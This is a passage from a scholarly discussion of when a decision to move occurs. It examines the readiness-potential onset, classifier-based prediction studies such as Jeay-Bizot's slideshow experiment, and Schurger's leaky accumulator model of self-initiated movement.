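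Libet's data contain similar discrepancies. His group published two onsets for each series, one judged by eye and one based on 90 per cent of the RP's area. For type II RPs the two averages are close, at 535 and 527 ms, but the two measures can differ widely within a single series. In one student's first session, the onset was 550 ms by eye and 1,076 ms by area. In a session with another student, it was 800 ms by eye and 593 ms by area.

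The area measure alone did not reverse the order of RP onset and mean W time in any series. When Libet's group also applied the skin pulse correction to W time, awareness came before RP onset in two series from one student, by 65 and 33 ms.

When Verbaarschot, Farquhar and Haselager (2015) repeated Libet's experiment in *Lost in time*, one method of finding the onset of the readiness potential (RP) placed it after the intention for one participant. They argue that averages cannot establish a causal relation between the RP and the intention, because the RP would have to come first in every individual case. This is a demanding standard, since an apparent exception could come from an error in the measured onset or in the participant's report. Still, a cause cannot follow its effect, so an exception that survived better measurement would show that the RP had not produced the intention on that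 occasion.

The measured onset also depends on the baseline. In *Time to Move Again* (2016), Verleger, Haake and colleagues asked 16 people to press a mouse key at times of their own choosing, but at least 1, 2, 3 or 5 seconds after the previous press. They defined onset as the last moment the curve rose above 20 per cent of its later height, and warned that the result "critically depended on the choice of baseline". The RP began earlier when people had to leave longer intervals, although the key press was the same.

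If the onset is the decision, people decided further ahead when they had longer to wait. That is possible, but Verleger and colleagues suspected that the build-up belongs to a slow rhythm people use to space out their movements. Their evidence was mixed. Counting the seconds or hearing a regular tick should have reduced the need for such a rhythm and made the RP smaller, but the RP did not shrink in either case. The method may also explain part of the shift in onset, because they used the lowest point between movements as the baseline and searched a longer stretch for it when the intervals were longer.

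Other routine processing can move the onset. *From intention to action* (Jeay-Bizot, 2026) reports that subtracting a baseline can distort both the apparent onset and the size of early signals. An earlier thesis, *Lost in Time... The search for conscious intentions and Readiness Potentials* (Verbaarschot), reports that averaging and filtering can shift the onset in either direction.

### Curves with no starting point

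All these methods presuppose that there is an onset to find. Schurger and colleagues point out that whether there is one depends on the shape of the curve. In some studies, including Libet's, the RP looks like a straight ramp with a corner where it leaves the baseline, but in others, including Kornhuber and Deecke's 1965 study, it looks more like an exponential curve, which has no corner.

An exponential rise follows the formula *V*(*t*) = *V*₀e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *t* is the time before the movement, *V*₀ is the final voltage and *τ* sets how steeply the curve climbs. Going back in time by *τ* divides the voltage by about 2.7, whatever the starting point, so every stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same duration. The voltage also gets closer to zero further back in time but never reaches it. The curve therefore has no point that stands out as the beginning.

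A researcher can still define the onset as the moment when the curve reaches a chosen fraction *f* of its final height. This moment comes *τ* ln(1/*f*) before the movement. If *τ* is 300 ms, the onset is 483 ms before the movement for a fraction of 20 per cent, 691 ms for 10 per cent, 899 ms for 5 per cent and 1,382 ms for 1 per cent. Halving the fraction moves the onset 208 ms earlier, and nothing in the curve favours one fraction over another.

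Collecting more data would not solve the problem. The smallest departure a t-test can detect is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so four times as many participants would halve it and move the onset of this curve about 208 ms earlier. As the sample grew, the measured onset of a straight ramp would approach the point where the ramp begins, but the onset of an exponential rise would keep moving earlier, even though when someone decided to press a button cannot depend on how many other people the laboratory tested.

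Schurger and colleagues regard the true shape of the RP as an open question. A defender of the onset definition can also point to Libet's type II RPs, which his group described as starting relatively abruptly. If that description is right, the averaged RP has a real starting point, at least in those series.

### From the average to the single trial

Even when the average starts to rise at a clear point, a typical trial may show no change at that point. If activity jumped from zero to its full height on each trial, and the jumps were spread evenly over the last 535 ms before the movement, the average would be a straight ramp beginning at 535 ms. But only the earliest trial would show any change by then. On half of the trials the jump would come in the last 268 ms, and on more than a third it would come in the last 192 ms, after the mean W time for type II series.

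Libet and colleagues considered a milder version of this problem, in which a few trials with unusually early activity pull the onset of the average forward. They replied that such trials should not turn up in series after series, yet the onset preceded the mean W time in all 37. They added that a few early trials could not produce the steep start of a type II RP. This is a good answer to the worry about stray trials, but it does not address an even spread, which would recur in every series and would also produce a steep start. Libet's group thought that only "specially biased distributions" could get round their arguments, but an even spread is not especially peculiar.

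They also assumed that on trials where the RP started earlier, awareness came earlier too. Schlegel, Alexander and colleagues later looked for a similar link using the hand-specific lateralized readiness potential, and found that its onset did not vary with W time within individual participants.

Researchers have tried to observe the RP on single trials. Schurger and colleagues describe one attempt that combined signals from many electrodes and detected events at varying times before movement, but these events were statistically no different from the ordinary fluctuations of a resting brain. Attempts to predict movements in real time by detecting individual RPs did only modestly better than chance. Even with electrodes implanted in human brain tissue, the build-up is clear in the average but hard to see on single trials. These failures are weak evidence that single trials have no RP, because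 the background activity in EEG could easily hide one.

There is better evidence that the build-up itself is real. Researchers have recorded a similar rise in nerve-cell activity before movement in monkeys, rodents, fish and even crayfish, so the RP is not peculiar to scalp electrodes. But the onset definition also requires a process that begins at a definite moment on each trial, and the average alone cannot show that there is one.

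### What the early activity might be

Even if better recordings revealed a definite start to the activity on every trial, 535 ms before the movement, the brain might not be carrying out a decision at that point. Mele, who disputes Libet's dating, objects that the early activity could instead be an urge to flex soon, a preparation for flexing, or a cause of a later decision. Any of these can precede a decision and help bring it about. Similarly, the smell of coffee may lead someone to decide to buy a cup, but the decision comes after the smell.

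The long delay before the movement gives some support to this objection. Schurger and colleagues ask why the lag between deciding to make a simple movement and making it should vary widely and last up to a second or more. People who flex a finger in response to a signal usually start within a fraction of that time. If the student had already decided to flex now, it is unclear why the movement took a few hundred milliseconds longer than a response to a signal would.

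Trevena and Miller (2010), in *Brain preparation before a voluntary action*, tested whether the activity follows a decision to move by looking for it before decisions not to move. Their participants waited for a tone that came at an unpredictable time, and only then spontaneously decided whether to tap a key quickly or do nothing. The negative activity before the decision was no stronger when people went on to move than when they did not. Trevena and Miller concluded that this activity is not specific to preparing a movement, so Libet could not take it as a sign that the brain had started one.

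Gomes (2010), in *Preparing to move and deciding not to move*, doubts that this bears on Libet's experiment. Libet's students chose when to move, whereas here the tone set the time and the participants chose whether to move. The activity before the tone also barely reached 2 millionths of a volt and grew steadily for more than 2.5 seconds, while Libet's RPs could reach 10 millionths and began about half a second before the movement. Gomes identifies the weaker signal as a contingent negative variation, a slow wave that appears when people are waiting for a cue.

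This criticism is persuasive about the activity before the tone. Participants were not supposed to decide until they heard it, so a wave that had been growing for seconds was probably anticipation. But Gomes also notes that after the tone, a larger potential, much more like an RP, appeared at the top of the head and was very similar whether or not the person moved. Gomes suggests that people prepared to move as soon as the tone came, then held back if they decided against it. If so, RP-like activity can begin before a decision, even when the decision is not to move.

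Gomes compares this with another of Libet's experiments, in which people had to prepare to move at a set clock time and then cancel 100 to 200 ms beforehand. An RP appeared although nobody moved. Since the instructions required people to cancel, it is hard to argue that they had decided to move. Jeay-Bizot's dissertation adds that when people felt that their decisions were spontaneous, the early signals did not differ according to what they decided. Schurger and colleagues also cite reports of RPs in decision tasks that involve no movement.

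A defender of the onset definition can reply that people sometimes change their minds. Someone who decides to flex and cancels 300 ms later has still decided, so the lack of a movement does not prove that no decision occurred. This reply helps account for the urges that Libet's students let pass, but it is less convincing for people who were told from the start to cancel.

The better reply is that Libet's students had little to decide. They had already agreed to flex on each trial, and only the timing was left open. If the activity that begins at RP onset fixes the timing, a defender can argue that this activity was the whole decision. Calling it an urge or a preparation would then only change its label, and anyone who claims that a separate act of settling occurs in the last 200 ms would have to show that it does.

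Gomes offers a different argument for an early, unconscious start. Libet's students were told to move immediately after deciding, so a long preparation must have begun before they consciously decided. Gomes may be right about the preparation, but the argument counts against the onset definition. If the students moved as soon as they had decided, they decided shortly before the movement, after the build-up had begun.

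The better reply also needs evidence that the early activity fixes the moment. A movement should normally follow the activity, and the activity should be much less common when no movement follows. A movement-locked average cannot show this because it includes only recordings that ended in a movement. When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compared trials with and without a movement, they could reliably tell them apart only from about 0.1 seconds before the press. One of the paper's reviewers objected that 15 people might be too few to reveal subtle earlier differences. Larger samples may well find some, but a subtle difference would mean only that a movement had become slightly more likely, not that the person had already settled on moving.

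## The moment the act becomes predictable as the decision

If early brain activity fixes when someone will move, an observer who could read that activity should be able to predict the movement. Under the predictability definition, a decision has occurred once brain activity allows an observer to predict the act better than chance. One advantage over the onset definition is that prediction succeeds only if the activity before an act is related to what the person goes on to do.

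This definition is incomplete until researchers specify what they are predicting, which could be which of two buttons someone will press, when they will press it, or whether they will press at all. In most studies, a computer program called a classifier makes the prediction. Researchers train it on recordings labelled with what the person did, then test it on other recordings. If two outcomes are equally common, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

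### Predicting which button

The best-known predictions come from *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind nerve cell activity but reveal fine spatial patterns that EEG cannot pick up. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button and pressed it at once, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed 21.6 seconds into the trial, and they placed about 89 per cent of their decisions in the last second before the press.

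Using patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, the classifier could predict which button people would press 7 seconds before the reported decision. Allowing for the lag in the blood-oxygen signal, Soon and colleagues put the lead at up to 10 seconds. These early predictions were right at most about 60 per cent of the time. The timing of the press became predictable about 5 seconds ahead, mainly from the supplementary motor area (SMA), a region near the top of the brain that helps prepare movements. Taken literally, the predictability definition implies that people decided which button to press some seconds before they decided when to press it.

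Soon and colleagues came close to adopting this definition when they suggested, as one interpretation, that the brain first made "the actual decision" in the frontopolar cortex. They were more cautious in a press release on the German science news service idw, saying they did not yet know where the final decision is made or whether people can still reverse what these areas have prepared. People can reverse a decision they have already made, so reversibility alone would not show that the early activity was less than a decision. But a brain state that only favours one button is not yet a decision, and a prediction accuracy of 60 per cent could reflect either a weak tendency or a settled choice that the scanner recorded poorly.

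Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner aimed only at the frontopolar cortex. In data from 11 people, the choice of button became predictable about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, and accuracy peaked at 57 per cent just before it. The classifier reached this accuracy on combined patterns rather than single presses. Each five-minute run contained about 11 presses, from which Bode and colleagues estimated one pattern for all the left presses and one for all the right presses.

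Bode and colleagues used "decision time" to mean the moment when participants became aware of their decision, yet they concluded that unconscious activity shapes decisions long before then. These are consistent if shaping a decision is different from making one. They also suggested that the activity slowly drifts towards a stable pattern, and that a conscious decision occurs once the pattern is stable enough. If so, which button a participant will press becomes predictable during the drift, and the decision comes at the end of it.

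The philosopher Sorrentino Marques (2015), in *Different kinds of decisions and an experiment on unconscious generation*, objects that Bode and colleagues studied one kind of decision and drew conclusions about all of them. She classifies decisions by whether the person reflects and whether they actively decide. Someone who buys a sweater after considering the season and their budget has reflected. Someone with two piles of laundry and no reason to start with either may make themselves pick one, actively deciding without reflecting. A chess player who works out the best move may find that they already intend to make it, with no further act of deciding. Someone who reads "press any key to continue" usually presses one without reflecting or actively deciding.

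Sorrentino Marques puts the button task in the same class as pressing any key, because participants were instructed to relax and not think about the upcoming task. If they obeyed, they had no doubt to resolve and found themselves intending to press one of the buttons. Her warning against generalizing from trivial choices is sound, but participants may still have faced a question. The instructions didn't specify whether to press left or right, and some participants may have briefly wondered which to choose. Her criticism also doesn't establish when the intention began. Even an intention acquired passively begins at some time, and the early pattern could be its beginning or something that leads up to it.

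### Predicting that a movement is coming

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, achieved much higher accuracy by recording inside the brain. Their 12 participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The participants did a version of Libet's task in which they pressed a key, and they reported that the urge came an average of 193 ms before the press.

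The electrodes picked up 760 units (single nerve cells or small clusters of them) in the medial frontal lobe, which includes the SMA. Of these, 17 per cent changed their firing rate in the last 400 ms before W time, compared with 8 per cent of the units in the temporal lobe. A classifier using 256 SMA units was more than 80 per cent accurate on single trials 700 ms before W time, nearly 0.9 seconds before the key press.

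Fried and colleagues' classifier was 80 per cent accurate at telling activity shortly before the urge from activity earlier in the same trial. Every trial ended in a key press, so this figure does not mean that an observer who saw the late pattern and expected a key press would have been right 80 per cent of the time. In their model, the will to move emerges when the change in firing rate crosses a threshold, so they did not place the decision at the first moment the act became predictable.

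The longest lead times for predicting when an act will occur come from mice. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained mice to pull a lever for water without a cue, while a camera recorded activity across the surface of the brain. By comparing activity before rewarded pulls with activity at random times in the session, the researchers could predict pulls 3 to 5 seconds ahead, and in some cases earlier.

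During those seconds the mice licked and shifted about, and they often pulled the lever again after much less than 3 seconds. The classifier could therefore have been detecting an earlier movement, or the first steps of a sequence that ended in the pull. When Mitelut and colleagues excluded periods with other pulls or licks, the lead time fell, in some mice from 4 seconds to 2. One reviewer suspected that removing the effects of small facial and postural movements might cut it to as little as 0.15 seconds. In reply, Mitelut and colleagues added analyses that they said showed no regular sequence of movements before the pulls. The dispute matters because a movement that has already begun is easy to predict, and its early stages reveal little about when the animal decided to make it.

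### Why a prediction is not a decision

One participant in the study by Bode and colleagues pressed the left button 59 per cent of the time. Anyone who knew this could have predicted "left" on every trial and been right more often than the classifier at its best. They could have made these predictions before the participant arrived, when the participant had not yet decided on any of the presses. The imbalance shows that a fact about a person can predict a choice better than chance without being the choice itself. It does not explain the classifier's success, because each test included one left pattern and one right pattern.

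Habits can do the same from one trial to the next. Sorrentino Marques cites a suggestion by Lages and Jaworska that people in such tasks try to balance their left and right presses, and so remember what they pressed last. Someone who has just pressed left twice would then be more likely to press right, and traces in the brain of the earlier presses would help to predict the next one. Bode and colleagues found little sign of regular sequences, but they accepted that a slight unconscious bias could contribute to the early patterns. They replied that choices would still be predictable before awareness, which is true, but a tendency to press right after two lefts is different from a decision to do so.

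Even highly accurate prediction would not establish when a decision occurs. If a commuter catches the 8.15 train on four working days out of five, a prediction the night before that she will catch it will be right 80 per cent of the time. Yet on some mornings she decides to go in only after waking up and considering working at home.

The definition can also date a decision too late. If someone settles on a movement through activity that the electrodes do not detect, the act will become predictable only when the electrodes pick up some later effect. As with the onset of an average, the date can move earlier when researchers collect more data, because they can then detect weaker predictability. It takes about 200 independent test trials to distinguish 57 per cent accuracy from chance by two standard errors, and about 2,500 to distinguish 52 per cent.

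### Build-ups that lead to nothing

Suppose a build-up of brain activity precedes each of a person's 40 movements, and the same build-up also occurs 360 times without a movement. A movement-locked average, which leaves out those 360 occasions, will show the build-up clearly. But an observer who predicted a movement at every build-up would be right one time in ten. Researchers have to examine recordings from periods without movement to discover this.

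Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, used a simple model to show how badly this omission can mislead. In the model, a walker steps left or right at random along a line between two walls. Each wall has a button that lights a lamp, but only if the power is on. The power comes on rarely, for a single step, regardless of where the walker is, so most presses light nothing.

Rusconi and Valleriani collected the steps that led up to each flash and trained a classifier to identify which lamp had flashed. Accuracy climbed above 50 per cent several steps before the flash and reached 100 per cent at the flash. This happened because the walker moves one step at a time, so it must be near the left wall shortly before it lights the left lamp. Someone watching the walker live could not use its position to predict which lamp would flash next, because the walker will usually cross the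 room many times before the power comes on. When Rusconi and Valleriani let the walker jump to any position in a single step, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent.

The classifier succeeded because the researchers had aligned the recordings to the flash, which gave them information that no observer would have had at the time. The more slowly the walker drifted, the further back the apparent prediction reached. Soon's and Bode's groups also aligned slow signals to a choice and used them to identify which of two outcomes had followed. The model shows that researchers can correctly classify a signal recorded well before an event, even if nothing had settled the outcome by then, but it does not prove that the two groups' early predictions arose this way.

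### The slideshow experiment

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues designed their slideshow experiment to include the missing comparison. They liken the problem to dieting, because people tend to gain weight before they start a diet, but weight gain poorly predicts when they will start one.

Before each photograph, participants saw the word "manual" or "automatic" on the screen. In manual trials, they changed the picture by pressing the button after waiting at least about 3 seconds, without counting. In automatic trials, they only watched, and the computer changed the picture after a delay drawn from the participant's own earlier waiting times. The two kinds of trial came in random order. In both, participants viewed a picture for a similar time and expected it to change, but only the manual trials ended in a movement. Each of the 15 participants completed between 350 and 1,400 trials.

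The classifier was trained to distinguish manual trials from automatic ones using half a second of EEG at a time. It combined 200 simple rules, each testing whether one feature of the signal was above or below a threshold. Training each new rule gave extra weight to the examples the previous one had misclassified. The features came from 23 electrodes and the differences between every pair of them, and covered slow trends and fast rhythms. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues moved the half-second window along the recording in steps of 0.02 seconds and labelled each result with the time at which the window ended. They tested the classifier on trials it had not seen and scored it by how often it would rank a random manual trial as more "manual" than a random automatic one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

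Just after the press, the average score was 0.87. Going back in time, it dropped steeply and was close to 0.5 by 0.1 seconds before the press. The exact time at which the movement became predictable depended on the method:

| How they calculated the time | Result, relative to the button press |
|---|---|
| Average score, onset judged by eye | 0.44 s before |
| Average score, 90 per cent of area | 0.34 s before |
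| Average score, t-test | 0.10 s before |
| Average score, t-test, without three unusually early participants | 0.02 s before |
| Each trial's first lasting correct classification, typical participant | 0.085 s before |
| Each participant's score lastingly above chance, typical participant | 0.02 s after |

The predictability definition therefore also has the measurement problems of the onset definition. The by-eye and t-test values differ by a third of a second, partly because a few participants shifted the average forward. But with each of the three standard methods, the movement became predictable much later than the averaged brain activity began to rise. By eye, the gap averaged about 0.9 seconds.

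Jeay-Bizot and colleagues then analysed the same manual trials in the field's usual way, comparing each window with one from 3 to 2.5 seconds before the same press instead of with the automatic trials. The movement now seemed to become predictable about 1 second earlier when they timed it from single trials, and about 2 seconds earlier when they timed it from each participant's score.

To test whether this comparison could create a spurious effect, they ran it on two sets of simulated signals. One set consisted of pink noise, which is random but dominated by slow fluctuations. The other came from an accumulator model and was aligned on the moment of threshold crossing. In each set, they randomly labelled half of the trials "manual" and half "automatic". The comparison between labels stayed at chance, as expected, but the comparison with an earlier window produced a convincing rise well before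 the end. In slow signals, values tend to differ more the further apart they are in time, and a classifier can learn that difference even if no event separates the two windows.

Fried and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, so their lead time may be partly an artefact. Their recordings do suggest a real link with the coming movement, because many more frontal units changed their firing before the reported urge than before randomly shifted times. But every trial ended in a movement, so they could not tell how often the same changes occurred without one.

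Pressing a button to see the next photograph is less spontaneous than flexing a wrist on an urge, so Jeay-Bizot and colleagues gave three more people a version closer to Libet's. On manual trials, participants pressed when they felt an urge. On automatic trials, they watched for urges but did not act on them. The results were much the same. The sample is small, but the comparison is particularly good because participants were looking for urges in both kinds of trial.

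### What the reviewers questioned

The published reviews praise the matched trials but dispute how much they show. According to one reviewer, the main claim depends on treating the failure to find an early difference in 15 people as evidence that there was none. The average score was already slightly above 0.5 before the last 0.1 seconds, and the averaged brain activity in the two conditions looked different starting about half a second before the press. The reviewer also thought some details of the processing might have added noise to the recordings.

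Jeay-Bizot and colleagues point out that their classifier performed very well around the time of the press, and that it easily detected slow changes when they compared late windows with early ones. The reviewer replies that finding large differences does not guarantee finding small ones. The experiment supports this reply. After reading "manual", participants intended to press at some point in the trial, and after reading "automatic" they did not. This difference in intention lasted until the picture changed, but the classifier could not detect it for most of that time. A person can therefore have a settled intention to act, at least later, without the classifier detecting it.

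While the word was still on the screen, however, the classifier could separate the two kinds of trial, with individual scores peaking at about 0.65. Manual trials ended in a press and automatic ones did not, so the classifier could use brain activity to predict the press better than chance several seconds in advance. Under a strict reading of the predictability definition, the decision would occur at that point, when the participant had only read an instruction. The movement then became unpredictable again until just before it happened. To avoid this result, the definition must require predicting that the person will press now, not just at some point in the trial.

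Another objection is that the classifier used half-second windows. A score labelled 0.1 seconds before the press used activity from 0.6 to 0.1 seconds before it, so earlier activity may have contributed to the classifier's success. This is a fair objection to claims about which activity the classifier used, but it casts less doubt on the timing. If activity 0.5 seconds before the press had been enough to predict the movement, the classifier should also have succeeded with a window ending at 0.4 seconds, which would have included that activity. The objection is stronger if the useful information lay in a change that ran from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds before the press, because only the later windows would have captured all of it.

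Both reviewers also noted that Jeay-Bizot and colleagues wanted to time commitment to a movement but compared trials that differed in whether a movement occurred. A classifier can tell these trials apart by detecting the command to the muscles, or even the movement itself, without detecting when the person became committed to moving.

Fried and colleagues measured a lag of about 93 ms between the first muscle activity and the key press. If the lag was similar in the slideshow task, the classifier began to succeed around when the finger muscles became active. That is too late to decide to press, so 0.1 seconds before the press is better understood as a time by which the decision had already happened. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues describe their result as consistent with W time and the point of no return, but the usual estimates for both are around 0.2 seconds before movement.

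### What would count against a late decision

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues designed the experiment to test between two accounts. They reasoned that a classifier should be able to predict the movement early if the brain commits to it early, but only close to the movement if the brain commits late. One reviewer objected that early prediction is also compatible with a late decision, because activity half a second or more before a press could predict the press by leading up to a decision that the person has not yet made.

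The objection is correct, and an accumulator model makes it stronger. In such a model, a movement within the next half-second is more likely when the noisy quantity is already close to its threshold. Movement trials should therefore differ somewhat from no-movement trials well before the threshold crossing, although nothing is settled until then. This version of the late-decision account thus implies some early predictability. Its absence could mean that EEG is too noisy to show the difference, or that the build-up in both kinds of trial is mostly anticipation of the next picture. The simulations do not help distinguish these explanations, because the simulated "automatic" trials also ended in a threshold crossing.

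So both a failure to predict the movement early and a modest success would fit the late-decision account. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept the second point when they discuss participants whose presses were predictable almost as early as their averaged activity began to rise. They argue that inferring an early decision from such cases would be a logical mistake. This is consistent with their main argument, which relies on a failure to predict. If the early build-up were a commitment to move now, it should predict movement, and it did not. That argument counts against treating the build-up as the decision, but it does not confirm a late decision, because the experiment could not easily have produced evidence against one.

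To refute the late-decision account, researchers would need evidence that people were already settled early on. If the decision is defined by predictability, a suitable test is whether the movement almost always follows unless something new intervenes. By half a second before the press, the classifier would have to separate movement from no movement nearly perfectly, not just score slightly above 0.5. Its score would also have to rise abruptly and then level off, because if activity in the last few hundred milliseconds still improved the prediction, that activity might still be affecting the outcome. The press would also have to follow at a fairly regular delay, since otherwise the early state might be a commitment to press soon rather than now.

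The comparison would also have to change, because people knew on automatic trials that they were not going to press. Even a perfect early separation between the two kinds of trial could have reflected their knowledge of the instruction. A stricter comparison would use moments within manual trials when the participant could have pressed but waited at least several more seconds. If one brain state regularly came half a second before a press and almost never occurred at those other moments, the late-decision account would be hard to defend. Its supporters could still say that the person was very likely to press but had not yet decided. They would then have to explain what the last half-second contributed, since the outcome was already almost certain.

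Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that an early commitment might exist in individual nerve cells without showing up in EEG. The most direct way to look for one would be to record from individual cells, as Fried and colleagues did, but also include moments when people could have moved but did not.

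## Threshold crossing as the decision

The moment when an act becomes predictable depends partly on the observer, since a better classifier can predict the act earlier without any change in the person. The threshold definition instead places a decision to move at an event in the brain, the moment when a quantity that has been building up there first reaches the level that triggers the movement. Modellers call this quantity the decision variable. The idea comes from accumulator models, which psychologists developed to explain how people judge what they see.

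### Accumulators in perceptual choice

In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots. Some drift together to the left or right while the others move at random, and the person presses one of two buttons to report the direction. In an accumulator model, each instant of viewing supplies a little evidence mixed with noise, and the brain keeps a running total. The total starts between two thresholds, one for each button, and the first threshold it reaches determines the response. When the motion is strong, the total reaches a threshold quickly, and it is usually the correct one. When the motion is weak, noise has more influence, so responses are slower and more often wrong.

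Seeing the dots and moving the finger also take time, so modellers add a "non-decision time" to the time the total takes to reach a threshold. They estimate both parts from the pattern of response times and errors. In *Lateralized Readiness Potentials Reveal Properties of a Neural Mechanism*, van Vugt, Simen and colleagues (2014) estimated a non-decision time of 0.435 seconds for weak motion and 0.402 seconds for strong motion in 20 people. With their other estimates, the standard formula for the model gives an average time to threshold of about 0.53 and 0.38 seconds. Roughly half of the average response time is therefore not part of the decision as the model defines it.

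Non-decision time also changes with the task, so it is not a fixed property of nerves and muscles. When an arrow told the same people which button to press, the estimate fell to 0.219 seconds. Non-decision time includes everything the accumulator leaves out, and the model cannot show whether some of that should also count as deciding. According to *The Gated Cascade Diffusion Model*, EEG studies have found two signals that build up during such tasks, with a lag between them. One tracks the judgement about the stimulus, whichever limb will respond, and the other tracks preparation of the particular movement. A model with a single accumulator treats both as one process.

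### The leaky accumulator

Libet's task gives people no evidence about when to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the brain uses the same kind of mechanism anyway, and that its own random fluctuations largely determine when the total reaches the threshold. Their leaky stochastic accumulator has only one threshold, because there is only one movement to make. In each small time step Δ*t*, the decision variable *x* changes by

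Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

| Symbol | What it stands for | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | A constant push towards movement, representing the pressure to move at some point in the trial | 0.11 |
| *k* | The leak, which pulls *x* back towards zero more strongly the further it has gone | 0.5 |
| *ξ* | The noise, a new random number at each step, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | – |
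| *c* | The size of the noise | 0.1 |
| *β* | The threshold; the movement is triggered when *x* first reaches it | 0.298 |

The simulations use steps of one millisecond. If *x* is at 0.1, the push adds 0.00011 in the next step, the leak removes 0.00005, and the noise typically moves *x* up or down by about 0.003. The noise is therefore much larger than the push or the leak in a single step. But random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time, whereas the push adds up steadily. Over a full second, the push adds 0.11 and the noise typically moves *x* up or down by about 0.1.

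Without noise, *x* would level off where the leak removes as much as the push adds. This happens when *I* = *kx*, so *x* = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. Starting from zero, *x* would follow the curve *x*(*t*) = 0.22(1 − e^(−*t*/2)), reaching 0.087 after one second, 0.139 after two and 0.202 after five. The threshold is 0.298, so the push alone would never trigger a movement.

When we restore the noise, *x* fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1. This is larger than the remaining gap of 0.078 to the threshold, so *x* usually crosses within several seconds. If we keep the noise but remove the push, *x* fluctuates around zero and takes between two and three minutes on average to cross.

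### Why averaging backwards produces a ramp

Suppose someone starts well below stair 10 of a long staircase and repeatedly tosses a coin, going up one stair for heads and down one for tails, until they first reach stair 10. One toss before the end, they are always on stair 9. Two tosses before the end, they are always on stair 8, because the only other way to reach stair 9 is from stair 10, where they would already have stopped. Three tosses before the end, they are on stair 7 or stair 9, and further back they could be on any of a larger number of stairs. If we align many such walks on the final toss, their average position climbs to stair 10, even though the coin was fair throughout and no particular toss started the climb.

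The same thing happens in the accumulator. A movement-locked average includes only stretches that end in a movement, so in the model every trial is at 0.298 at the moment of crossing. Since *x* cannot change much in a few milliseconds, it must have been just below the threshold shortly before. Further back, the trials spread out because many paths lead to the threshold, and their average falls towards the usual values of *x*. This average looks like the readiness potential (RP) when it is turned upside down to match the negative voltage in EEG.

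The leak determines how far back the ramp extends. At the published setting, a displacement of *x* shrinks by about 63 per cent in two seconds, so *x* still depends partly on its value a second or two earlier. If each value were independent of the last, the average would stay flat until the crossing.

The ramp does not require a push. In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) set the push to zero and lowered the threshold to compensate. The average still had the shape of a readiness potential (RP), but the simulated waiting times no longer resembled those of real people. The main reason to include a push is therefore to produce realistic waiting times.

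### How well the model fits

To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people do 50 trials of Libet's task, pressing a button with the thumb. Two showed no RP, leaving 14 for the EEG analysis. The researchers scaled each person's waiting times by their average, then chose the push, leak and threshold that best reproduced the scaled times. With the same settings, the simulated RP closely matched the recorded one from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the press (*r*² = 0.96).

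Fitting the model's settings to the waiting times first makes this a fairer test than fitting them to the waiting times and the curve together. But a smooth rising curve is not hard to match, particularly since the modellers could also rescale its height, as Bogler and colleagues note. The model also leaves out some regularities in the behaviour. People tended to wait longer after a trial with a long wait, and they slightly preferred to press when the dot was in the lower half of the clock.

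Schurger and colleagues tested a new prediction in a second experiment. If activity drifts towards and away from the threshold throughout a trial, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when the person is not about to move. The researchers added a click at an unpredictable time in some trials and asked people to press as fast as they could if they heard it. People should respond faster if their activity is near the threshold when the click sounds.

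The results fitted this prediction. In 13 people, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the click itself. The researchers excluded the 4 per cent of trials in which participants said they had been just about to move anyway. If readiness simply grew with time, the fast responses should have come later in the trial, but they did not.

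This is good evidence that a slow negative drift can precede a movement without reflecting a decision to make it. It does not establish that such drifts trigger self-initiated movements, and Schurger and colleagues claim only to have shown that the RP could arise this way.

### Where the 150 milliseconds come from

The equation gives the time of the crossing, but the experiment records a button press. Schurger and colleagues assumed that the crossing comes about 150 ms before the press and that the remaining activity carries out the movement. Because there is no stimulus to perceive, this delay corresponds to the motor part of non-decision time. The muscle became active about 50 ms before the press, so the crossing would come about 100 ms before muscle activity, which is the zero point on Libet's scale.

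They chose this value for two main reasons. The hand-specific lateralized readiness potential rose most steeply 150 ms before the press, and an earlier study had found that the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord suddenly becomes more excitable about 100 ms before muscle activity. Both findings suggest that something important happens at about this time, but neither shows that an accumulator has reached its threshold. The model fitted the RP well with a delay of 200, 150 or 100 ms, and best at 100, so it hardly constrains the delay.

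The average W time in this experiment was 152 ms before the press, almost exactly when the crossing was assumed to occur. But the crossing time was not measured, and the fits could not distinguish between values 100 ms apart. The match is therefore consistent with the claim that people time their decisions accurately, but adds little evidence for it.

The lateralized potential may provide a more direct view of the threshold. Earlier work suggested that it reaches a critical level only when a movement follows, not when someone prepares a movement and then holds it back. Van Vugt and colleagues interpret the potential as the activity of a separate group of cells that detects when enough evidence has built up. In their model, these cells respond weakly to a growing input until it passes a critical value, and then their excitation of one another drives them to full activity.

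This switch takes time, so if the brain has one, a threshold crossing is a brief process rather than an instant. The lateralized potential peaked 92 ms before the response to the moving dots and 28 ms before the response to the arrows. A defender of the threshold definition could reasonably place the decision at the tipping point, after which the switch completes itself, but the peak would then come after the decision.

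### How much the constant push contributes

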